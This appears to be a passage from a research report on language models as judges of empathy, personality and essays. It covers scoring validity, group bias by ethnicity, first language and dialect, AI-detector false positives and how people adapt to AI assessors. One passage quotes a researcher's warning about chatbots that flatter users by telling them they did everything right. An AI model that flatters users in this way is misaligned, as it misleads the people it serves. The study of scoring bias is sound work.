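The best evidence on expressed empathy comes from Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, which appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They took 200 text conversations in which one party shared a personal problem and a person offered support. Fifty came from each of four collections, and each collection had its own framework, a set of questions for rating the support:

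- Empathetic Dialogues asks how empathic, relevant and fluent the replies are. The conversations are chats between paid online workers.
- EPITOME asks whether a reply expresses warmth, explores the person's feelings and communicates an understanding of them. The conversations come from mental health forums on Reddit.
- Perceived Empathy has nine questions, such as how far a reply would make the person feel understood or cared for. Volunteers had described a difficult situation and strangers wrote back.
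- Lend an Ear has six questions. It counts validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more and showing understanding in the supporter's favour, and unsolicited advice, talking about oneself and dismissing emotions against. The supporters were talking to a chatbot that played a troubled colleague.

That makes 21 questions on 50 conversations each, or 1,050 ratings per rater. Three experts in communication gave 3,150 ratings, and so did three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Crowdworkers, who are people paid online for small tasks, supplied another 2,844. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, and used Gemini for the main comparison after finding that the three models gave similar ratings. These are the averages over each framework's questions:

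| Framework | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| EPITOME | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Perceived Empathy | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Lend an Ear | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

The researchers' own summary gives somewhat lower expert averages for Empathetic Dialogues (0.41) and EPITOME (0.46), but the pattern is the same. Across all 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts.

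The comparison favoured the model in two ways. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than any one expert's. They also gave the models guidance on good support, based on their own reading of the research, and three examples scored by the experts, while the crowdworkers had little or no training. All three experts co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn one school's definition of empathic communication and apply it about as consistently as its members do.

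### Where the experts disagreed

Agreement depended heavily on the question, and experts agreed well when they had something visible to look for. The three pairs of experts had kappas from 0.62 to 0.73 on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, and Gemini agreed with them at 0.86. Practical advice was similarly easy to spot.

The experts agreed much less about understanding. On EPITOME's question about whether the reply communicates an understanding of the person's feelings, agreement was below 0.30 for two of the three pairs of experts. In Lend an Ear, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.37 to 0.47 on a similar question and from 0.25 to 0.58 on validating emotions. The lowest figure, 0.11, was for fluency, which has little to do with empathy. When experts differ this much, a model whose scores match one expert's won't match another's, and a single percentage for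 "shows understanding" doesn't show the disagreement.

The models failed most clearly at identifying remarks that dismiss emotions, which a firm that advises bereaved people probably most needs to catch. The median kappa between pairs of experts was 0.49, but Gemini's kappa with the experts was only 0.17, and the supplementary comparisons of all three models gave kappas between 0.05 and 0.14. Crowdworkers did no better, at 0.12. In one conversation, a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts rated as dismissive. Only one of four crowdworkers agreed. The others took it as validation, encouragement and understanding.

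Several of the 21 questions also turned out to be nearly the same question. The researchers calculated the variance inflation factor, which is

1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in one rating that the other ratings in the framework can predict. A factor of 10 means that they predict 90% of it. The experts' ratings exceeded 10 on all three questions in Empathetic Dialogues and on eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy. A manager who saw separate scores for "understood", "accepted" and "seen" would mostly be looking at one general impression three times.

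In Perceived Empathy, the people who had shared their problems also rated how the replies made them feel. On the six questions they answered, median agreement with their ratings was only 0.11 for the experts and 0.33 for the crowd. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the people seeking support and the crowd both gave generous ratings out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar. That is plausible, since most self-reports were at the top of the scale. But it doesn't close the gap between the second and third claims in the chain. A model that copies the experts has learned to score words, and there is little sign that its scores track whether the recipient felt understood.

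The researchers deliberately left out trait empathy. Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), a press article about the study, likewise describes empathy as a communication style that people can learn. The study therefore supports scoring messages, preferably on visible behaviour such as asking questions. It doesn't test whether a supporter would score similarly in another conversation, or whether the scores apply to speech or to people who know each other.

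### The template in models' replies

If a model judge scores empathy by its wording, the wording that models themselves produce becomes important. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, compared 3,265 replies by six models with 1,290 by people, all to Reddit posts by people seeking support. They sorted the language into ten tactics:

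- expressing one's own feelings, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that"
- empowerment, which praises the person's ability to cope
- validation, which tells them their feelings are reasonable
- giving information
- paraphrasing what they said
- reappraisal, which offers another way to see the situation
- self-disclosure, or sharing a similar experience
- advice
- offers of assistance
- questions

In the first study, 27 people with psychology degrees or similar training wrote 290 replies, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 wrote 303. Three raters marked which phrases used which tactics, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. In the second study, the human replies were the top-rated Reddit comments of at least 100 words on 1,000 posts. The other replies came from newer models in the same families, and a model labelled the tactics.

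The researchers gave each tactic a letter, turning each reply into a string, and then searched for a pattern that fitted as many replies as possible. The pattern starts with an optional expression of sympathy, followed by paraphrasing and validation in any order, and sometimes more sympathy or encouragement. Next come advice and information, tied back to the person's situation, and then stretches of reassurance alternate with more advice. For example, a reply that uses sympathy, paraphrase, validation, advice, information, reappraisal and advice, in that order, fits the pattern from start to finish.

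| Writers | Replies that fit the template | Average share of each fitting reply that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology graduates | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | 83–90% | 85–92% |
| Reddit commenters | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 3 | 60–83% | 81–91% |

The second study is the fairer test because the researchers built the template on the first study's replies. Most of the models' replies in the second study still fitted the template. Nearly every model reply paraphrased the post. In the first study, none of the models shared an experience of its own, whereas 17% of the graduates and 68% of the Reddit commenters did.

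Some of the contrast comes from the task. The models had instructions to act as a peer supporter and write an empathic reply of 100 to 150 words. The graduates had no word limit and wrote as a close friend would, while the Reddit commenters had no instructions at all. Some graduates may also have used a chatbot, which would make the human replies look more templated than they were. More recent models also seem to write templated replies, though. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models play the supporter in their coaching experiment, and found that the models' messages were much more alike than people's. The human conversations that the model judge scored highest were also more alike than average.

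### A checklist that rewards the template

Suppose a firm asks a chatbot for sample replies to upset clients and turns the replies' common features into a checklist, with one mark for each item. The items are the seven tactics in the template. A client says, "I laid the table for two again last night. I can't face these forms." Two advisers reply.

| Tactic | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
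| Expressing feeling | "I'm so sorry for your loss." | – |
| Paraphrasing | "It sounds as though the paperwork feels overwhelming." | – |
| Validation | "That's completely understandable." | – |
| Empowerment | "You've shown real strength in calling." | – |
| Information | "There's a guide on our website." | – |
| Advice | "Try taking the forms one at a time." | "Leave the forms for now." |
| Reappraisal | "Things will get easier." | – |
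| Marks | 7 out of 7 | 1 out of 7 |

Adviser B's whole reply was: "I did that for months after my mum died. Leave the forms for now, and we'll fill them in together on Friday." The adviser's own experience and the offer of help scored no points, and the models in the study seldom or never used these tactics. Adviser A's reply would need only a word or two changed to suit a client who had lost a dog or a job. Only the client could say which reply helped her more, but the checklist doesn't include her opinion.

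Another framework would score the same sentences differently. Lend an Ear treats unsolicited advice and talking about oneself as faults, so it would mark Adviser B down for mentioning a mother's death. Gueorguieva and colleagues, however, list self-disclosure as a way to express empathy. Neither choice is a mistake, but a firm that adopts one of them is also choosing a definition of good support, possibly without knowing it.

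A checklist also gives credit for validation when it is wrong. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers behind the 200-conversation study, warns in the Northwestern University article about chatbots that avoid hard truths by telling people they did everything right. If a client's mistake had invalidated a will, an adviser who told her that would earn the validation mark but mislead her. A model judge that gives an overall rating could avoid some such errors because it reads the reply as a whole. Pass or fail checks on dozens of separate points, like the Co-op's, are closer to the checklist.

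### Why readers rate models as more empathic

Readers who don't know the source usually prefer the models' replies. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, 500 people rated replies from 1 to 5 for empathy. The graduates' replies averaged 3.71, and the models' averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen model reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about six times in ten. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite a review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI, and another in which 13 of 15 studies did.

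Models' replies may be rated as more empathetic partly because they are longer. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) had 30 people rate replies to nine scenarios, such as delivering bad news or calming frustration. ChatGPT and Claude both averaged 4.1 out of 5, while health workers, who were filling in an online form for modest pay, averaged 2.6. Longer replies usually scored higher. In *Is ChatGPT More Empathetic than Humans?*, Welivita and Pu (2024) found that 600 raters scored GPT-4's replies about 10% higher than people's. GPT-4's replies were also longer, averaging 35 to 37 words and punctuation marks against 28. But length can't fully explain the ratings, because the psychology graduates averaged 234 words, as many as GPT-4 Turbo and far more than the other two models, and still got lower ratings.

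The template probably helps the models' ratings, because a reply that begins by repeating the writer's situation and calling their feelings reasonable shows at once that someone has read the post. Models do this almost every time, more regularly than people do. Readers in these experiments also have little chance to notice that the models reuse the template. Each person in the Gueorguieva study rated between four and eight replies, from a mixture of writers. Someone who confided in the same chatbot every week would see the pattern sooner.

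These results show that readers find a typical stranger's single message to another stranger less empathic than a model's. They don't show that people care less, and they don't cover what a friend can do beyond a single message, such as remembering the anniversary or turning up with a meal. Studies that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite found that people rate the same reply as less empathic when they learn that an AI wrote it. Part of what people value in an empathic message is apparently the belief that somebody meant it, which a transcript can't supply.

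Readers' preference for the template complicates the scoring of empathy in a way that doesn't arise with essays or physics answers. If readers do find the template empathic, some of the credit a judge gives for style match is credit for expressed empathy as readers perceive it. That credit is irrelevant variance only if the score is supposed to describe something else, such as how the caller felt or what kind of person the adviser is.

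### Personality from interviews

Employers who want to assess personality usually use questionnaires, which applicants can answer in whatever way makes them look best. Inferring personality from an interview is an attractive alternative. The traits inferred are usually the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews with 555 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. The participants also rated their own personality in the same session, and 518 had complete ratings. GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model then estimated these ratings from the transcripts. The scores were consistent but poor evidence of personality. Across three runs of GPT-4o Mini, the consistency of its trait scores was between 0.81 and 1, where 1 is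 perfect. But no model's estimates correlated with people's own ratings above 0.27 on any item, and agreement corrected for chance was below 0.10 in almost every case. On sociability, the correlations were negative for all three models.

These were research interviews about difficult periods in people's lives, which may reveal little about traits such as tidiness. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026), in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, studied a setting closer to hiring. Gemini 2.0 Flash inferred traits from recordings of 363 people in short online group discussions like those employers use in assessment centres. Its scores correlated with trait tests at 0.20 for openness and intelligence, and at 0.07 to 0.11 for emotional stability and conscientiousness.

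A correlation of 0.20 is small in practice. If an employer keeps the half of the candidates with the higher scores, the share who are truly in the top half on the trait is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

when both follow bell curves. For r = 0.20 that is 56%, where tossing a coin would give 50%. The study concludes that the scores are not good enough for selection by themselves, and reports that they would also disadvantage one gender. Even so, for most traits the model did slightly better than trained people who read the same kind of transcripts, so much of the limit lies in the material. A few minutes of discussion doesn't reveal very much about someone's personality to anybody.

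Longer or better-designed interviews do better. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an earlier program, trained on more than 3 million job-interview transcripts, that reached an average correlation of 0.37. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot ask 130 students and 88 working adults how they had behaved in particular situations at work. A language model's trait scores agreed moderately well with human raters' scores. They also helped predict how much participants went out of their way for colleagues, beyond what a personality questionnaire could. Trait claims need this kind of outside evidence, though participants reported the helpful behaviour themselves.

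In the same study, scores for different traits from one interview were too similar, a weakness that high agreement can hide. Much of what the scores captured seemed to come from the scoring method rather than from any particular trait. Purpose-built interview scorers have a similar problem. *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* reports an average correlation of 0.66 as evidence that the automated scores measured the intended competency, but an average correlation of 0.58 between supposedly different competencies. An employer who receives separate scores for teamwork and leadership may mostly be getting two measures of how well the candidate talks.

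Confidence is one candidate for that common ingredient. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) compared models' comments on confident and hedged interview answers. Command R+, the most even-handed model it describes, mentioned good soft skills nine times for confident answers and four times for hedged ones. Confidence may belong in a score for communication skill, depending on the job, but it has no obvious place in a score for conscientiousness.

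The models' use of the scale can also make a score look more precise than it is. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) had nine models rate answers to ten interview questions on a five-point scale, 4,600 ratings in all. To see how much of the scale they used, one can calculate the effective number of categories,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of ratings at each point. If a judge used all five points equally often, the result would be 5, and if it gave half the candidates a 3 and the other half a 4, it would be 2. The models' figure was 2.03. A candidate with a 3 and a rival with a 4 may therefore differ only in which side of a single blurred line they fell on.

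### The EU ban on inferring emotions

European law restricts some of these scores, but not according to whether the inferences behind them are valid. In *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*, an article in the trade publication CX Today, Fisher (2026) reports that since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A tool that flags stress so that managers can rate an employee's "emotional delivery" would fit neither exception well.

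The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system depends on biometric data. As Fisher explains it, such a system identifies or infers emotions or intentions from bodily signals, such as the sound of a voice, facial expressions, gestures or physiological readings. Software that detects a tremor in an adviser's voice and reports anxiety meets that definition, but software that classes the wording of a transcript as negative does not appear to, because a transcript doesn't capture the sound of the voice.

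A product's label doesn't determine whether the ban applies. Fisher points out that vendors use words such as "sentiment", "tone" and "empathy" for quite different functions, and that one platform may analyse both sides of a call. An employer would have to find out whether the score uses pitch, pace or volume. If the software transcribes the call and the language model receives only the text, the scoring uses no vocal features. If the software passes even one vocal measure to the model to infer stress, the employer may be violating the ban.

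Scoring expressed empathy from text can fall outside the ban for a second reason. Checking whether an adviser acknowledged a client's loss does not require inferring what the adviser felt. But a text-only system that reported an adviser was "irritated" or "uncaring" would also seem to escape the ban under the biometric definition, even though it infers inner states, which the ban addresses, and may have worse evidence for doing so. An employer can therefore comply with the ban and still have a score that means little.

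The prohibition covers workplaces and education, so it can protect advisers but not the customers who call them. Fisher reports that emotion recognition systems that remain legal will face the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. The Co-op's advisers work outside the EU, so the ban would not ordinarily protect them, whatever their software analysed.

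## Which people a model-set standard marks down

A model judge's average error can be zero even when it marks one group of people well below what they deserve. Suppose 1,000 candidates sit an exam marked out of 100, and a judge gives 900 of them half a mark too much and the other 100 four and a half marks too little. The 450 extra marks and the 450 missing marks cancel out, so the average error is zero even if the 100 are all the candidates with a particular first language.

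Testing organisations look for this by calculating a group difference:

group difference = (group's mean machine mark − group's mean human mark) / standard deviation of human marks

The standard deviation is calculated from the marks of everyone who took the test. If it is 10 here, the difference is +0.05 for the 900 and −0.45 for the 100. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation would turn the same loss of 4.5 marks into −0.9 for a group whose marks were close together and −0.3 for one whose marks were spread out.

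According to *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), the Educational Testing Service (ETS) commonly investigates differences above 0.10 or 0.15, which are 1 or 1.5 marks in the example. A difference that large starts an inquiry but doesn't decide its outcome. In one test that the guide describes, two essay questions had differences of 0.12 and 0.145 for ethnic groups. ETS accepted the first because the group was small and a review of the question found no real fairness problem. It stopped using the second for reported scores because the wording was potentially troublesome and the difference affected a large group.

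The formula for group difference counts only how far the machine's marks are above or below human markers' marks, so a gap in average marks between groups is not by itself a group difference. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* reports that ChatGPT gave Black students lower marks than Asian and Pacific Islander students, but calls the demographic bias minimal. Human markers' averages also differed between groups.

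### Ethnicity

Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o mark 13,121 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12, using the same six-point scale and scoring guide as human markers. Neither the model nor the markers knew the pupils' ethnicity. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, described the results from a June 2024 draft. GPT-4o's marks averaged 2.8 and the human markers' 3.7. Asian American pupils lost about 1.1 points, from 4.3 to 3.2, while white, Black and Hispanic pupils lost about 0.9. Adding 0.9 to every GPT-4o mark would correct for its lower average but leave Asian American pupils about 0.2 points below their human marks.

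Score compression could cause this even if the model did not respond to anything about ethnicity. Asian American pupils had the highest human marks, and GPT-4o gave only three essays a 6, compared with 732 from the human markers. If GPT-4o's mark rises by two-thirds of a point for each point on the human mark, a group whose human marks average 0.6 points above everyone else's loses an extra 0.2 points, which matches the draft. But compression should also have lowered low-scoring groups' marks less than white pupils' marks. In the rest of the essay collection, human markers gave Black pupils about half a point less than white pupils. If that was also true here, GPT-4o probably marked Black pupils down slightly for some other reason.

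Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) used that other half of the collection, 12,875 essays, in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on human marks and tested it on 2,000 essays. It overmarked every group, with differences from 0.146 for white pupils to 0.178 for pupils in a combined "others" category. The difference was above 0.15 for three of the five groups, but it varied by only about 0.03 between groups, so the model overmarked them all by similar amounts.

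Badola and colleagues then had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write extra training essays in imitation of pupils from the smaller groups. Every group's difference shrank, to between −0.02 and 0.09. The researchers had also asked the models to guess the ethnicity of the pupils they were imitating, and essays that followed a wrong guess helped about as much as the others. So the improvement probably didn't come from accurately imitating how each group writes. The extra essays included many more with very high and very low marks, which may explain the improvement.

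Older scoring programs sometimes erred in the other direction. The Hechinger Report cites a 2012 study in which e-rater, an ETS program, tended to overmark English test essays by students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Some of these students may have memorised well-built paragraphs that human markers recognised as off topic. A school therefore can't assume that a new scoring system will have the same bias as the last one.

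### First language

Comparing people whose work human markers rated at the same level should help separate bias from real differences in quality. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) makes this comparison using 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages. Gemma 3, a Google model with publicly available weights, scored the essays after training on 480 human-marked essays about other topics. The public data include only a low, medium or high band for each essay, and Gemma's marks fell in the right band 77.8% of the time.

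Within every band, Gemma gave higher marks to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was about 0.2 points on the five-point scale among essays that people had rated low and about 0.3 points among the rest. In the table, the offset is how many standard deviations Gemma's marks for a language were above or below the average for essays in the same band.

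| First language | Essays that people rated high | Share of those that Gemma rated medium | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | 14.4% | +0.55 |
| French | 41.8% | 20.7% | +0.32 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | 20.2% | +0.29 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | 24.9% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | 25.6% | −0.01 |
| Italian | 28.5% | 29.4% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | 31.4% | −0.10 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | 42.5% | −0.23 |
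| Arabic | 18.1% | 40.7% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | 48.4% | −0.34 |
| Korean | 23.0% | 42.3% | −0.34 |

Gemma gave only a medium to nearly half of the Japanese speakers whom human markers had rated high, compared with one in seven such German speakers. The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of those essays, 56 and 52, but their offsets have opposite signs.

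Gayed offers two explanations that the data can't fully separate. Gemma may be responding to features linked to a writer's first language, such as typical errors or ways of organising an argument, that have little to do with the quality the rubric describes. Or essays in the same band may differ in quality, with more German speakers near the top of the high band and more Japanese speakers near the bottom. The table gives some support to the second explanation. The offsets follow almost the same order as the share of essays that people rated high, with a rank correlation of about 0.96, and a language group with many high essays would probably also have more of them near the top of the band. But the same order could arise if the errors that lower human marks lower Gemma's marks even more.

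Exact human marks wouldn't remove the ambiguity. Because human marks contain random error, the best estimate of what someone deserves is between their mark and their group's average:

estimated quality = group mean + r × (human mark − group mean)

where r is the reliability of the human marks. Suppose two writers both get 65, r is 0.8, and their groups average 60 and 70. The estimates are 64 and 66. Even a perfect judge would then mark the two groups differently at the same human mark, and a simple comparison would count this as bias. McCaffrey and colleagues therefore suggest comparing people with equal true scores, meaning the average that all possible trained markers would give.

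German speakers also gained most in an earlier test that Gayed describes. Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) trained GPT-3.5 to mark essays by speakers of four languages, and it marked German speakers 0.29 standard deviations too high.

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) found smaller gaps among much younger writers. They used 541 essays by American third and fourth graders, many of whom were still learning English. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each marked the essays after seeing five marked examples. The current version of Project Essay Grade, which uses more than 800 measured features of a text, also marked them. On a scale from 6 to 30, Project Essay Grade's total marks were 0.69 points further from the human marks for English learners than for other pupils. None of the three language models had a significant gap of this kind. But among pupils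 with the same human mark, English-learner status still explained another 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the models' errors. This effect is small, and noise in the human marks could account for some of it.

### Dialect

The evidence on dialect is more about which texts models prefer than about the marks they give. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's draft answers during training. These matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for texts in African American Language than for texts in white mainstream English, and they often scored the African American Language texts lower. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models preferred to continue a passage in standard American English even when the passage was in African American English. Grammar triggered this preference more strongly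 than other features. A model with this preference might take marks off a physics answer for its grammar, but neither study had models mark pupils' work.

Mentioning a student's race in the prompt can also change the score. In a demonstration in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT scored the same essay higher when the prompt described the student as "White" than when it described the student as "Black". One demonstration doesn't show how often this happens. A school can leave such labels out, but the writing still carries some information about ethnicity. Badola and colleagues trained a small model to guess pupils' ethnicity from their essays, and it was right about 52.5% of the time, compared with 44% for always guessing the largest group.

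### Accents and deaf speakers

Scoring speech usually adds a step in which software turns the recording into text. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Suppose transcription software gets wrong or omits 5% of one adviser's words and 20% of another's, whose accent was rare in the recordings used to train it. If these errors occur at random, a five-word expression of sympathy will be transcribed correctly 77% of the time (0.95⁵) for the first adviser and 33% of the time (0.8⁵) for the second. A language model can often work out the intended words from context, so the real loss should be smaller, but it can't give credit for a sentence that is missing from the transcript.

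The human markers need to hear the recording. If they read the same transcripts as the machine, both will undermark the second adviser, and the group difference will be close to zero despite the fault.

On 19 March 2025, the legal advocacy group Public Justice, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf woman against Intuit, a financial software company, and HireVue, which sells video interview software (Public Justice, 2025). They filed it with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) identifies the claimant as D.K., an Indigenous and Deaf woman who speaks with a deaf accent and who applied to become a seasonal manager at Intuit. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, she says she asked for captions produced by a person. Bloomberg Government's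 *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reports her claims that the tool didn't subtitle all the spoken questions and instructions and couldn't accurately turn her speech into text. She did not get the promotion. In her own account, published by the ACLU of Florida, she says the feedback advised her to "practice active listening".

The filing is a request for these agencies to investigate allegations, not a finding that a company broke the law. The two alleged faults need different remedies. A better transcript would make an answer's score more accurate, but it wouldn't help an applicant who couldn't follow the question.

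### When people's own writing looks machine-made

Judges that favour model-like text, as in the résumé experiment, penalise people whose writing differs from a chatbot's. Software that detects AI writing can instead penalise people whose own writing resembles a chatbot's. The best-known figure comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese education forum and 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, but they were almost always right about the American essays.

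The first author's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports an average false positive rate of 61.22% for the TOEFL essays, or 390 of 637 verdicts. The seven detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the 91 essays. At least one detector flagged 89 of them, so a teacher who tried detectors until one gave a positive result would have accused almost everybody.

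The essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest, meaning that a language model could predict their words more easily. The two sets of writers also differed in age and task, but the researchers tested the effect of wording directly by changing it. When ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with word choices more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, so students could use a chatbot to avoid being falsely accused of using one. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

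These results describe the detectors of 2023. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a 2026 review, pools six experiments and reports that detectors wrongly flagged a median of 55.7% of honest essays by non-native writers and 3.2% of those by native writers. The experiments may still include old detectors, so these medians are weak evidence about any particular current product.

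Bias against non-native authors seems to depend on the product. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (2025) tested three detectors on research abstracts that people had written and a chatbot had then improved. GPTZero gave non-native authors' abstracts an average AI score of 44.6%, compared with 30.7% for native authors. ZeroGPT and DetectGPT scored the non-native authors slightly lower than the native ones. Scores varied greatly within each group, and the abstracts did contain some AI wording, so the results don't measure how often the detectors falsely accuse people.

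### Comparing the machine with the human process

Using the group difference assumes that human markers, taken together, are unbiased, as McCaffrey and colleagues state. Suppose instead that human markers give one group 3 marks too few on a test with a standard deviation of 10, while a machine marks the group fairly. The group difference would be +0.3, and an organisation that adjusted the machine to remove it would bring back the markers' bias. A machine trained to copy those markers would share their bias but have a group difference near zero.

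Human marking can be unfair. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* argues that markers' judgements drift as they tire and that their impressions of a student can affect the grade. In its trials, AI grades were close to instructors' grades on average, but the trials did not test either set of grades for bias.

Huang and Wilson had a second person mark 57 of their essays to make a more direct comparison. On the development of ideas, scored from 1 to 5, the gap between the two human markers was 0.26 points larger for English learners than for other pupils. None of the three language models had a significant gap of this kind on that criterion, so replacing one person with a model might have treated English learners more evenly. But the human markers had no such gap on the other five criteria, and with so few essays this one could be chance.

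Human scorers can also correct some errors as they happen. An interviewer who doesn't understand a deaf applicant's answer can ask her to repeat it, but software that scores a finished recording cannot.

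## How people change when a model scores them

Most studies of machine marking test how a model marks a fixed set of work. In real exams and hiring, people try to find out what scores well and change what they do. If enough of them change, the whole pool of work moves towards what the model rewards. The new pool can then become the norm when examiners grade on a curve, pick specimen answers from recent scripts or train the next scoring program on them. After that, a piece of work can get a lower grade than equally good work got the year before.

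### Washback and performative prediction

Language testers call the effect of a test on teaching and learning "washback", and it can be good or bad. An English exam that includes a conversation gives teachers a reason to spend lessons on speaking, while one that measures writing through multiple-choice grammar questions gives them a reason to drill grammar and set fewer essays. Pupils get better at what earns marks, and whether they also get better at English depends on how much of English the exam covers. If a model judge adds marks for style match, teachers have a reason to teach that style.

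Performative prediction, an idea from machine learning, helps work out where this process ends. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher repayments make default more likely. If the bank then updates its predictions using the new defaults, borrowers' behaviour changes again. A prediction rule is performatively stable when it best fits the behaviour it causes, so refitting it to that behaviour leaves it unchanged.

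Here is an invented example from marking. Suppose the number of linking phrases in an essay, such as "as a result", tracks quality perfectly while nobody knows that it counts. A scoring program multiplies the number by a weight, w, which starts at 1. Pupils find out and add linking phrases in proportion to w. Some do it much more than others, and this varies as much as quality does but is unrelated to it. If the developers now refit the program to fresh expert marks, the best new weight is

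new w = 1 / (1 + w²)

With repeated refitting, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at about 0.68. The scores then correlate with quality at 0.83. Without refitting, the weight would stay at 1 and the correlation would be 0.71. Refitting recovers part of the correlation lost when pupils found out, but it needs new expert marks each time, and people often use a model to avoid paying for those.

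### A toy model of the loop

A second invented example follows the people instead of the program. Suppose the average style match in a group of candidates starts at 0.30, and each round of marking closes 20% of the distance between the average and 1:

new average = old average + 0.2 × (1 − old average)

The judge gives 10 marks for a full style match, as in the earlier illustrative equation, and everyone's quality stays the same. One candidate starts at the average and never adapts.

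| Round | Average style match | Average marks for style | How far the candidate is behind the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 9.2 | 6.2 |

Grading on a curve bases grades on distance from the average. If marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, a candidate who is 3.4 marks below the average is at about the 37th percentile instead of in the middle of the group. With a fixed pass mark, the candidate's result wouldn't change even if everyone else's rose. But an exam board that saw more people passing might raise the pass mark, and the candidate would still lose out.

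The 20% is made up, and the model assumes that people move towards the judge's style, which research has to establish. It also assumes that the style does nothing to improve an essay. If writing more like a chatbot makes some essays clearer, the candidate deserves to lose some of the 3.4 marks. If the judge gives no marks for style, the gap stays at zero however much everyone's writing changes.

### What people do when they expect an AI assessor

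*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies comparing people who were told an AI would assess them with people who were told a person would. The studies included 13,342 people, most of them recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated how they would approach a task, on scales from 1 to 7. Those who expected an AI assessor described themselves as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). They also believed much more strongly that their assessor would value analysis over intuition, and this belief accounted for part of the difference in how they described themselves.

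Another study had people describe themselves twice, at least four days apart. In the first round, people who expected no assessment rated their analytical approach at 5.42 on average, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People thus adjust their answers for human assessors too, but by less. If an employer had required a rating above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified only under AI assessment. That figure probably overstates the effect, because people answer the same questionnaire a little differently on different days.

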